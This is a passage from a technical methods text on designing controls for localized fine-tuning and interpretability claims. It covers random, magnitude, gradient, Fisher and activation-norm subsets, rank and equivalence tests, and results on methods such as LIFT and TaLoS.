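Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the closer precedent is pruning after training, where individual weights matter. But pruning deletes weights that freezing would leave in use, so a random update mask can succeed where a random pruning mask would fail. The pruning experiments are a good reason to run the shuffle on update masks, but we can't predict the result from them.

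### Magnitude subsets

The score for a magnitude subset is the absolute value of the weight, |θᵢ|. Researchers usually select the largest weights, which are assumed to contribute most to the model's output. They can also select the smallest, since changing these is assumed to disturb the model least. In the toy model, global ranking selects m₁ and m₂ as the largest weights and a₁ and a₄ as the smallest.

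Global ranking compares weights whose scales may be unrelated to their importance. Lee and colleagues object that normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through a network, affect the size of the weights. If such a layer directly follows a matrix, multiplying every weight in the matrix by ten leaves the model's output essentially unchanged but moves those weights to the top of a global ranking. Ranking within each matrix avoids this. Bhardwaj and colleagues rank within each layer and select the same small percentage from each. A control should instead select as many weights in each matrix as the localized mask does.

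A researcher should score whole components by their mean absolute weight, because a sum would favour large components. An MLP block in Ministral-8B has about 151 million weights and an attention head has at most about 2 million, so ranking by sums would place nearly every block above every head.

To test whether a localized subset succeeds because of the size of its weights, the researcher can sort each matrix's weights into bands by size and shuffle the mask within each band. The control then has nearly the same distribution of weight sizes as the localized subset. A subset of the largest weights is a less direct test. It shows whether selecting for size works, but the localized weights may be only somewhat larger than average. Matching weight sizes matters more in a trained model than in Singh and Liu's untrained networks. If localization favours large weights, an ordinary shuffle replaces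 them with typical ones, and that change alone could cause a drop in performance.

### Gradient subsets

To build a gradient subset, the researcher runs a small sample of task data through the starting model and computes the gradient of the loss for every eligible parameter, without updating the model. The researcher can then rank the parameters by one of several scores based on these gradients.

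#### Absolute gradient and gradient times weight

The simplest score is the absolute value of the average gradient, |gᵢ|.

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much the loss would change if a weight disappeared. They multiplied each weight θᵢ by a switch cᵢ, which is one when the connection is present and zero when it is deleted. Testing millions of deletions one by one would take too long, so they used the rate at which the loss changes as the switch starts to turn off:

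∂L/∂cᵢ = θᵢ × gᵢ

The score is the absolute value, |θᵢgᵢ|. For m₂ in the toy model, θᵢgᵢ is −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, so deleting this weight should raise the loss by about 0.24. For m₄ the product is +0.10, so deletion should lower the loss by about 0.10. Both weights count as important because the score ignores the sign. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same score to choose which weights to train. The deletion argument justifies this use only indirectly, because training can move a small weight as far as a large one.

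The three scores select these weights in the toy model:

| Rule | Global ranking | One weight per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | m₁, m₂ | a₃, m₁ |
| Absolute gradient | a₁, a₄ | a₁, m₂ |
| Gradient × weight | m₂, m₄ | a₁, m₂ |

Under global ranking, each rule selects a different pair of weights. The gradient rule selects only attention weights for training, while magnitude and gradient times weight select only MLP weights, so a difference in performance could come from the component type. When each rule selects one weight per matrix instead, gradient and gradient times weight select the same pair. They disagreed under global ranking only because the MLP weights have a larger scale. The magnitude subset still differs from both.

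#### Squared gradients

Squaring the gradient for each example before averaging gives the diagonal Fisher information. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, chose it because it estimates how much a small change to a parameter would alter the model's predictions. With N examples, the score is

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ E[(∂ log p(y | xₙ)/∂θᵢ)²]

where p(y | xₙ) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input xₙ. The expectation E averages over possible answers, weighted by those same probabilities.

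Whether gradients are averaged before or after squaring can change how weights rank. Suppose one weight has gradients of 1 and −1 on two examples, and another has 0.4 on both. The average gradients are 0 and 0.4, so the absolute gradient ranks the second weight higher. The average squared gradients are 1 and 0.16, so the Fisher score ranks the first higher. The first weight strongly affects both predictions, but its gradients cancel, so a first training step on both examples together would not change it.

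The empirical Fisher, a common shortcut, uses only the correct answer for each example. Sung and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version, but the two can differ greatly in scale when the model already performs the task well. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct one of two answers, the average squared gradient with respect to its output score is 0.0099 in the full version and 0.0001 in the empirical one. Examples that the model gets wrong therefore dominate the empirical ranking.

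"Fisher selection" is also ambiguous unless the order is stated, because Sung and colleagues train the parameters with the highest Fisher scores, while Iurada and colleagues train those with the lowest. Iurada and colleagues also refine their mask over several rounds, because a single estimate can be noisy.

#### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the current weights can miss an important parameter. Take a model with a single weight w = 1 and a loss of (1 − w)². The gradient is zero, so gradient times weight is zero as well, yet deleting the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline θ′, often zero, to the current weights:

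IGᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(θ′ + α(θ − θ′)) dα

In the example, the average gradient along the path is −1, so the score has an absolute value of 1 and equals the true change in loss.

The accuracy requires more computation, since 20 points on the path take 20 backward passes. The zero baseline is also awkward for a deep network, because shrinking all the weights together weakens the signal in every layer. Researchers often vary the activations of one component instead and keep the weights fixed. The score then ranks components or neurons, and the researcher must convert it into a mask over their weights.

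#### Scores for unlearning

Unlearning involves two datasets: a forget set, whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, whose knowledge it should keep. A simple score subtracts one gradient's size from the other's:

Sᵢ = |gᵢ on the forget set| − λ × |gᵢ on the retain set|

The constant λ sets how strongly to avoid parameters that the retained knowledge uses. The same subtraction works with Fisher scores.

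Subtracting gradient sizes ignores direction, which Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) take into account in *To Forget or Not?*. Their method, MemFlex, scores whole modules of the model. For each forget example, they replace the correct answer with a random one and compute the gradient, repeat this five times, and average the results. They do the same for the retain set. MemFlex then selects a module if the forget gradient is large on average and the cosine between the two gradients (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) is below a threshold.

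Suppose two modules have two weights each:

| Module | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Difference in average size | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction with λ = 1 ranks module A above module B. But the gradients nearly coincide in A, so a step that disrupts the answers to be forgotten would tend to disrupt the retained ones too. In B, the same step would leave the retained answers unchanged to first order, and a cosine threshold of 0.5 would select only B. MemFlex's thresholds don't fix the number of parameters selected, so a researcher using the rule as a control has to adjust them until the selected modules match the parameter count of the localized subset.

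Gradient rules are also used as localization methods. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning, classifies MemFlex as a localization-based method, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses gradient times weight to find circuits in image networks. When the localization under test is a gradient score, a gradient subset is not an independent control, so a magnitude or activation subset must be used instead.

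### Activation norm as a fourth cheap control

An activation-norm subset contains the components with the largest outputs on task prompts. With h_c(xₙ) for the output of component c on prompt xₙ, the score is

A_c = (1/N) Σₙ ‖h_c(xₙ)‖

where the bars denote the length of the vector, averaged over the tokens in the prompt. Ha Xuan and colleagues compute such a score from 64 task prompts, which took about 19 seconds because it needs only forward passes. Longer vectors tend to have larger norms, so it is safer to rank heads and MLP blocks separately, or to divide by the square root of the vector's length.

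The activation-norm score uses the same kind of data as a causal localization but involves no causal test. A component may be highly active because every answer needs the same punctuation, or because it is active on all text. If an activation-norm subset does as well as a patching-based one, knowing which components are most active on the task may have been enough to get that result.

### Which explanation each control rules out

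| Control | Rival explanation for the localized subset's success |
|---|---|
| Global random | Sparsity: any update this small would do as well |
| Layer-matched random | Layer and component type: any parameters in the same places would do |
| Magnitude | Weight scale: large (or small) weights are the better ones to train |
| Gradient | Sensitivity: the loss responds strongly to these parameters |
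| Activation norm | Exposure: any rule that sees task data can find the active components |

If a localized subset beats a control, that is evidence against the explanation in that control's row, provided nothing else differs between the two subsets. Magnitude, gradient and activation subsets should therefore also match the localized subset's layer profile. If parameters are ranked globally, a gradient control might do worse only because all its parameters come from one layer.

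The gradient and activation rules use task data to select parameters, while the random and magnitude rules do not, so the comparison needs a further check for this difference. Ha Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in their comparison and suggest computing activation norms without task data to measure how much using that data contributes. Another approach, suggested by the corrupted-data test of Su and colleagues, is to repeat the localization with mismatched answers and then train on the correct data. If the resulting mask works as well as the original, the link between questions and answers contributed nothing to the selection.

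Frankle and colleagues also inverted each ranking, keeping the weights its score rated least important. Accuracy fell for three of the four methods, as it should if the scores are informative. It didn't change for GraSP, which casts doubt on the theory behind that score. A researcher can test a localization the same way by training the lowest-scoring parameters within the same matrices.

### What has to be equal

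Components differ greatly in size, so subsets with the same number of components can have very different numbers of parameters. Suppose a localization selects five heads and five MLP blocks in Ministral-8B. A random draw of ten from the model's 1,152 heads and 36 blocks will contain no MLP block nearly three quarters of the time, and the localized subset will then have at least 30 times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving their random control the same number of components (800) and the same ratio of attention to MLP components as their localized subset. Their components are whole weight matrices of different sizes, so the parameter counts still need checking. They also don't match the distribution of components across layers.

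Capping each layer's share of the budget does not equalize the layer profiles either. Ha Xuan and colleagues cap each layer at 40% and reserve at least 20% for each component type under all their selection rules. Even so, the last third of the model contains 65% of the activation-norm selections, 46% of the causal ones and 37% of the random and magnitude ones. A difference between the activation-norm and causal subsets could therefore come partly from depth.

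With LoRA, the adapter rank should be the same for each component type, and so should the total number of added parameters. But at the same rank, a 4,096 × 12,288 matrix gets twice as many trainable parameters as a 4,096 × 4,096 one. Halving the rank of the larger adapter would equalize the counts, but it would also restrict the updates it can make. Selecting the same mix of matrix types for every subset keeps both the rank and the parameter count equal.

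Comparing the masks after placing the adapters is also useful, because some differences between them may have disappeared. Ha Xuan and colleagues score individual heads but attach adapters to whole weight matrices, which the heads in a layer share, so masks that select different heads in a layer can end up training the same matrices. Their causal and magnitude subsets also have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 for MLP blocks, compared with 0.08 for heads. Because the two subsets share most of their MLP blocks, a tie between them provides little evidence about the choice of blocks.

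Equal tuning effort means giving each subset the same number of learning-rate trials and using the same rule to choose its best run on validation data. The learning rate itself can differ between subsets. In the toy model, the pair with the largest gradients accounts for 83% of the total squared gradient, the gradient-times-weight pair for 11% and the magnitude pair for 8%, so their best learning rates may differ widely. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a single rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, for all their sparse language-model masks, which may suit some masks better than others.

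The training data must be the same for every subset, and all rules that use data to select parameters should use the same examples. If a causal localization uses 1,000 specially written prompts, the gradient control should be computed on those prompts too. None of the rules should use test examples.

The size of the update is harder to equalize, since it depends on how training goes. A subset may preserve old abilities better only because its weights moved less. Researchers can measure the distance between the starting and final weights, and compare retained abilities when each run first reaches the same score on the target task. If the localized run has lost 2 points on other tasks by the time it reaches 80% on the target, and the control has lost 5 by the same score, the difference can't be due to the localized run learning less of the target task.

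## How many random subsets are needed, and what counts as beating them?

Even if a random subset is perfectly matched, another draw might score quite differently. The control is therefore a distribution of scores, and a single draw gives one point from it.

The best evidence on how much random subsets' scores can vary comes from ablation studies, which disable parts of a model and measure the effect on its answers. These studies involve no training, so each extra random subset requires only another evaluation. Scores may vary less for update masks, because the frozen weights still work. Nearly all of the 20 random masks that Adewuyi and colleagues trained matched full training.

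### How far one draw can mislead

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for the attention heads behind induction, the ability to predict B after a sequence such as "A B … A". As a control, Xu disabled equally many random heads in the same layers. In the Pythia 1B model this raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, as if the random heads had been suppressing the ability. Xu then drew eight more random sets for this model and for two others:

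| Model | Accuracy with all heads | First random set | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60 |

The first set of Pythia heads scored higher than all eight later sets. The finite test set can't explain the spread, because an accuracy of 8% on 2,000 sequences has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Xu disabled some of the first set's heads separately and found no consistent cause.

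Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. That rule would have failed in a companion study, Xu (2026), *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, on a task that involves continuing a sequence such as the days of the week. Disabling five heads chosen for their attention pattern lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 38 points, while disabling one random set from the same layers lowered it by only 3.4 points. But across ten random sets, the average loss was 21.0 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5 and effects ranging from a 73-point loss to a 1-point gain.

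The table compares this result with others from the same study. In the indirect-object task, the model must name the person who receives something. The last column shows the gap between the chosen heads and the random mean, measured in standard deviations of the random sets.

| Model and task | Chosen heads | Ten random sets (mean ± SD) | Ratio of effects | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, indirect object | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
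| Pythia, indirect object | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMo, indirect object | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, sequences | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Pythia, sequences | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Xu reports the ratios, which become very large when the random mean is near zero. On the indirect-object task, the ratio for the OLMoE heads is nearly five times that for Pythia's, but Pythia's heads are slightly farther from the random sets after accounting for the spread. Xu attributes the wide spread on the sequence task to the first layer, where heads process the input and removing any five does damage. This explanation fits OLMo, whose five chosen heads are all in that layer, but none of Pythia's chosen heads are.

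### The rank test

A rank test compares the localized subset with the individual random ones and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. If m is the number of random subsets and b is how many of them score at least as well as the localized one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The formula follows from assuming that the localized subset is just another random draw. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) call this assumption exchangeability in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*. Under it, the localized subset's score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks at least as high as observed is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

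| Random subsets drawn | Lowest possible p | How many may match or beat the localized subset at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | Cannot reach 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.091 | Cannot reach 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 39 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 |

On the Pythia sequence task, at least one of the ten random sets did more damage than the chosen heads, so the p-value is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

A common mistake is to use b/m instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With three draws, b/m is zero whenever the localized subset ranks first, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the false-positive rate is 9.5%.

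Nineteen training runs may be feasible. Ha Xuan and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes to train and evaluate each subset, so nineteen would take three to five hours. A researcher who plans nineteen draws can also stop as soon as one random subset matches the localized one, because p will then be at least 0.10.

Fischer and Ramdas provide a more flexible version of the test that lets the researcher stop at any time or add draws later. The researcher in effect starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets at fair odds that the localized subset will beat the next random one. After T straight wins, the researcher can have at most T + 1 dollars. The p-value is one divided by the largest sum held so far, so reaching 0.05 requires 20 dollars and still takes at least nineteen draws.

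Testing many localizations requires more random subsets per test. With 15 tests, the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 15, giving 1/300, so each test needs at least 299 random subsets.

The test is valid only if the researcher obtains every score in the same way, with the same amount of tuning. If the localized score averages five training runs and each random score comes from one, the localized score is less noisy and no longer equally likely to take every rank. Ties are common when accuracy is measured on a few hundred test examples. Counting them against the localized subset keeps the test valid but makes a real advantage harder to detect.

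#### Which random subsets, and how many of them to beat

A low p-value applies only to the kind of random subset that the researcher drew. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones and required each published circuit to beat at least 90% of the distribution from which the random ones were drawn. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, one of the four, which completes variable names in code documentation, no longer passed.

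Beating random subsets on average is a weaker result than beating nearly all of them. Suppose the localized subset scores 80, and random subsets' scores are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 79 and a standard deviation of 2. Enough runs would confirm the one-point advantage over the mean, but about 31% of random subsets would still score above 80. Drawing three random subsets and keeping the best would therefore beat the localized subset about two times in three, without any localization.

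### Subsets, training seeds and test examples

Random subsets score differently partly because they contain different parameters. Retraining the same subset with a different seed also changes its score, because the seed sets the order of the data and other random choices. The last source of variation is the finite test set, which gives only an estimate of each model's true accuracy.

Suppose a researcher trains K random subsets with S seeds each. If the variance is σ²ₛᵤᵦ between subsets and σ²ₛₑₑ𝒹 between seeds, their mean score has a variance of

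σ²ₛᵤᵦ / K + σ²ₛₑₑ𝒹 / (K × S)

plus a term for the test examples. Only drawing more subsets reduces the first term. Take standard deviations of 3 points between subsets and 2 between seeds, and enough computing time for nine runs. Training one subset with nine seeds gives a standard error of √(9 + 4/9), or 3.1 points. Training nine subsets with one seed each gives √(9/9 + 4/9), or 1.2. A researcher who repeats a single random subset many times learns a lot about that subset and little about random subsets in general.

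Pooling test examples across seeds hides the same problem. Suppose a model averages 80% accuracy on 200 test examples over three seeds. Treating the 600 predictions as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±3.2 points. But if the three accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval based on them is ±9.9, even with the test set held fixed. It is this wide partly because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Ha Xuan and colleagues pool 600 predictions in this way, although the standard deviation between seeds was 0.034 for their random control and 0.057 for their magnitude control.

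*The MultiBERTs* (2021) shows how much the choice of what to resample can matter. It compares two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, using 25 pretraining seeds for each and a test covering 60 occupations. The difference in bias was 0.064. The paper estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and recomputes the difference. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so a difference that looked strong when only the seeds were resampled was no longer statistically significant.

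For random subsets, the same approach would average over the seeds within each subset, then resample the subsets and the test examples. The localized and random models should share each resampled set of test examples, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But a bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. With three seeds, there are only ten different resamples, ignoring order.

### Why a tie needs its own test

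A p-value above 0.05 means the experiment did not detect a difference, possibly because it was too small. On the Pythia sequence task, the chosen heads did 17 points more damage than the average random set, but this difference was not distinguishable from chance with ten draws. This result does not show that the chosen heads are equivalent to random ones.

To support a claim of equality, the researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a true difference larger than this margin. In the usual version, the two subsets count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

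The margin should depend on the claim. In the earlier example, full fine-tuning scored 70 and the localized update scored 82. If localization would not be worth doing when a random subset recovers 90% of this 12-point gain, the margin is the remaining 10%, or 1.2 points. The researcher must set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

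| 90% interval for localized minus random | Conclusion with a margin of 1.2 |
|---|---|
| −4.0 to 5.0 | Inconclusive |
| −0.6 to 1.0 | Equivalent |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | Localized is better, but by too little to matter |
| 1.5 to 4.0 | Localized is better by more than the margin |

Showing that two subsets are equivalent can take many more runs than showing that one is much better. Suppose their true averages are equal and single runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. An 80% chance of showing that the averages are within 1.2 points of each other then requires about 48 runs of each, with a new random subset for every control run.

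Some tests described as equivalence tests assume equivalence instead of requiring evidence for it. Shi and colleagues assume that a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and reject this only if there is enough evidence against it. A circuit therefore passes more easily when there are fewer test examples. They acknowledge not studying how often the test misses a real difference. All four circuits from trained models failed despite this leniency.

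### Reporting several budgets

The result can also depend on the budget. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small group of components makes code models prefer Python to other languages. They studied five base models and three alternative languages, giving 15 settings. In each, they ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by the effect of ablating them, kept the top few as candidates, and searched these for a circuit. They then copied the circuit's activations from a prompt in the other language into a Python prompt and measured the shift in the model's preference. They repeated this with 30 random sets of the circuit's size.

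With 12 candidates, the circuit beat the random sets in only one of the 15 settings, CodeLlama-7B with Rust. With 40, it also beat them in five others. A researcher who had tried only 12 candidates would probably have concluded that the preference is not localized.

The six successes also differ greatly in effect. On a preference score that runs from −1 to 1, two of the circuits produced shifts of 1.25 and 0.61, while the other four produced shifts of less than 0.07. The search can also discard most of its candidates, so their number doesn't fix the size of a circuit the way a budget fixes the size of a mask. The circuits found among 40 candidates contained from 1 to all 40 components.

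Kumar and colleagues used a t-test, which compares averages, and corrected for running 15 tests. Thirty random sets are too few for a rank test here, because the lowest possible p-value would be 1/31, or 0.032. Under the same correction, no circuit could pass unless at least ten of the 15 beat every random set.

One recommendation is to report a localization claim as a curve over subset sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides an example for ablation. It varies the maximum share of components in a circuit from 1% to 30%, and compares each circuit with random components from outside it, matched in number and type. This control becomes harder to build as circuits grow. In two of the paper's Gemma models, one method found circuits that were more than 93% MLP blocks. Each layer has only one such block, so few are left outside a large circuit to use in the control.

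When an intervention is tested at several subset sizes, the random control should be too. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) puts all of a model's heads in random order and removes the first 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, then repeats this with four more orders. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so one influential head near the start of an order affects the rest of its curve. Five orders therefore provide only five independent draws, however many sizes are tested, and the lowest possible p-value in a rank test is 1/6. The random sets also match the targeted sets in number of heads but not in the layers those heads come from.

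#### Correcting for the choice of budget

Testing several budgets and reporting the best one gives the localized subset extra chances to win by luck. Giving the random subsets the same choice corrects for this. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) does so when testing whether four heads that matter for a task also rank highly on a measure of attention. All four were among the top 38 of 192 heads, the threshold fixed in advance, and randomly shuffling the scores among the heads gave p = 0.0013. Taking the best of three thresholds for each shuffle raised p to 0.0037, and also taking the best of three attention measures raised it to 0.0133.

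To compare update masks across budgets, the researcher computes a curve of score against budget for the localized subset and for each random one. At each budget, the researcher subtracts the average of all the curves, including the localized one, and then ranks the curves by their largest lead over that average. The published plot should show every random curve, because a mean with an error bar can hide a single random subset that beats the localized one.

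### Comparing whole trade-off curves

An update meant to teach a skill or remove a fact without harming other abilities needs two scores, one for the target change and one for the abilities it should preserve. Training longer often improves one at the expense of the other. Comparing retained abilities at a single matched target score, as suggested earlier, covers only one point of this trade-off.

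Saving several checkpoints from each run gives a curve of retained ability against target score. The curves may cross, with localization doing less damage during light training and more during heavy training. Averaging the retained score over a range of target scores chosen in advance gives one number per curve, which can be used in the rank test.

Some runs may never reach the highest target scores in the range. Excluding those runs would favour whichever kind of subset fails more often, since only its successful runs would count. The researcher can instead assign the worst possible retained score to the missing part of the curve, or restrict the range to target scores that every run reaches.

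## Do magnitude and gradient selection themselves beat random selection?

A magnitude or gradient subset is a stricter control than a random one only if it performs better. Suppose a localized subset scores 82, a random subset 80 and a magnitude subset 76. A researcher who ran only the magnitude control would report a six-point advantage, although the localized subset beats the random one by only two points.

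Researchers have tested magnitude and gradient selection in sparse fine-tuning, which trains a small share of the weights to save memory or limit damage, without making claims about mechanisms. On two image-generation tasks, choosing the largest weights did worse than random selection, while choosing by gradient score did better on one task and worse on the other. More elaborate rules have beaten random masks, though in one case most of the gain came from the type of layer the rule used. Researchers therefore can't omit the random subset by assuming that a magnitude or gradient subset is harder to beat.

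### Five selection rules at the same budget

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the selection methods directly by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on 90 images in a painting style (Paintings) and separately on 54 images with a blue-fire effect (Bluefire). Each mask covered about 2% of the weights. They applied the trained weight changes at full, three-quarter and half strength, then scored the generated images with HPSv2, an automatic estimate of human preference. The table gives each mask's score at full strength and at its best strength.

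| Mask | Paintings, full | Paintings, best | Bluefire, full | Bluefire, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.7 | 32.7 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| Largest weights | 29.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Largest gradients | 30.3 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Largest gradient × weight | 29.8 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| Evenly spaced rows or columns, plus the diagonal | 31.2 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.7 |

Random selection beat magnitude selection in every column. It also beat both gradient scores on Paintings and lost to both on Bluefire, by at most 0.3 when each mask was at its best strength. The evenly spaced mask, which uses neither the weights' values nor any data, had or tied for the highest score throughout.

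The individual scores have standard deviations of about 1.5 to 2. If these describe the spread across the 630 or 900 generated images, the averages are precise to about 0.1, and variation between images alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.4. But generating more images doesn't show how another random mask or training run would score. HPSv2 is also an imperfect measure of learning. On Paintings, every mask scored higher at lower strength, so images probably get higher scores for staying close to the original model's output as well as for adopting the new style.

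The distribution of selected weights across layers probably doesn't explain the magnitude mask's poor result, because the magnitude mask takes the same share of weights from each layer, as a random mask does on average. The learning rate could matter more. All the sparse masks used 10⁻⁴, the same rate as LoRA, and the random mask may have needed a higher one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained 1% of LLaMA-7B's weights and measured its average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests. The gradient mask scored 76.6%, the magnitude mask 77.0% and the gradient-times-weight mask 77.4%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. These results don't include a random mask, so they can't show whether the choice of weights contributed to the lead over LoRA. Xu and Zhang's random masks also matched or beat LoRA at several parameter budgets.

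Another result suggests that a weight's magnitude rank matters somewhat. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a separate set of weights for each of three tasks, first using the largest 1% for every task, then giving the tasks the first, second and third percent of the ranking. The second arrangement lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on BoolQ and 1.6 on ARC-Easy. PIQA stayed at 79.71%, probably because it kept the largest 1%. These are single runs, and even the third percent consists of unusually large weights.

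### Magnitude after low-rank approximation

Magnitude selection may work better with a different measure of size. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. The strength of each pattern is its singular value. The LIFT method, from *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), adds up only the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, selects the positions with the largest absolute values in the result, and trains the original weights at those positions.

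LIFT favours weights that belong to a strong shared pattern over large weights that stand alone. In a matrix with rows (2, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), ordinary magnitude selection ranks the 3 first. But the four 2s form a pattern of strength 4, while the 3 forms one of strength 3. If LIFT keeps only the strongest pattern, the 2s stay unchanged and the 3 becomes zero, so LIFT selects the 2s.

Liu and colleagues compared LIFT with four other selection rules on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and four random seeds. LIFT beat random selection and selection by largest weight, largest gradient and movement score, which favours weights that training pushes away from zero. It also beat full fine-tuning, for example scoring 46.46% against 44.50% on LLaMA-3.2-3B.

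They also built masks from the weakest patterns, randomly chosen patterns, and a mixture of the strongest and weakest. On seven arithmetic tests, masks from the strongest patterns did best. This is a useful control because the versions differ only in which patterns they keep.

LIFT also beat SIFT, an earlier method that selects weights by their gradients, when both trained 5% of RoBERTa-large. Averaged over eight language tasks, LIFT scored 89.44, SIFT 87.97 and full fine-tuning 88.92. Here the same four learning rates were tried for both sparse methods, so an untuned rate is less likely to explain the gap between them.

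#### What could explain LIFT's lead

LIFT ranks weights separately within each matrix, so a random mask with the same budget in every matrix would have the same layer profile. A fair comparison should also refresh the random mask on LIFT's schedule, because LIFT recalculates its mask during training and may change well over 5% of the weights by the end. The interval between recalculations also affected accuracy, and intermediate values between 50 and 1,000 steps worked best. The random mask also needs its own learning rate, which at a 5% budget would be about 20 times the full fine-tuning rate under the rule derived earlier.

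The budget also affects the result. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on commonsense reasoning at five budgets, LIFT beat full fine-tuning at the three smallest and scored 2.5 to 3 points lower at the two largest. Their main results use the budget at which each method scored best on the test data, so LIFT had five chances to beat a single full fine-tuning score.

The LIFT paper tested whether LIFT finds important weights by adding small random noise to the weights that each rule selected. Noise on LIFT's weights reduced LLaMA-2-7B's arithmetic accuracy to zero, while the same amount of noise on the weights chosen by the other rules had little effect. When noise was added to enough of LIFT's weights, the model no longer completed "Madrid is located in the country of" with "Spain".

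The results of this test may partly reflect how the selected weights are arranged. The researchers repeated it on random matrices, which contain no learned knowledge, and measured the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch an input. Adding noise to the weights LIFT selected greatly increased this norm, while adding it to randomly selected weights or the largest weights barely changed it. This is probably because LIFT's selections cluster in certain rows and columns, where noise adds up instead of averaging out.

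Clustering could also affect training. Shuffling whole rows and columns of a LIFT mask would keep the clustering but move the selected positions. If training with the shuffled mask worked as well as with the original, the clustering would explain LIFT's success better than the particular weights it selects.

### Why some methods train the least sensitive weights

LIFT trains weights that strongly affect the model, while TaLoS, a method from Iurada and colleagues, trains weights that have little effect on it. TaLoS is designed for fine-tuning a model separately on several tasks and then combining the results, so training on one task should not affect performance on the others.

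The combination uses task vectors, which are lists of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Adding several vectors to the original model should give it all the corresponding skills, and subtracting one should remove that skill. Both operations fail if the changes for one task disturb another task.

TaLoS chooses its weights as follows:

1. Score each weight by its diagonal Fisher information (the average squared gradient) on the task's data, using one answer per example sampled from the model's own output probabilities.
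2. Exclude the weights with the highest scores.
3. Repeat the scoring with the excluded weights shrunk almost to zero, and exclude more weights. About four rounds of ten batches each are enough.
4. Restore the original model and train only the weights that remain, usually about 10% of the total.

The method assumes that weights with little effect on one task also have little effect on others. To test this, Iurada and colleagues used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of the weights and deleted them. The models' accuracy on the other tasks stayed about the same. In ViT-B/32, a small image model, the sets of weights selected with different tasks' data had an average Jaccard similarity above 0.7, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The similarity was lower in T5-Small, a language model, at 0.3 to 0.5.

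The table compares TaLoS with full fine-tuning and LoTA, which trains the weights that changed most in a short preliminary run. The first three result columns give the average accuracy after adding all the task vectors. The last three give the accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task, so lower is better in these columns.

| Model | Add: full | Add: LoTA | Add: TaLoS | Remove: full | Remove: LoTA | Remove: TaLoS |
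|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.25 | 64.94 | 79.67 | 24.04 | 21.09 | 11.03 |
| ViT-L/14 | 86.09 | 87.66 | 88.37 | 20.61 | 22.11 | 10.68 |
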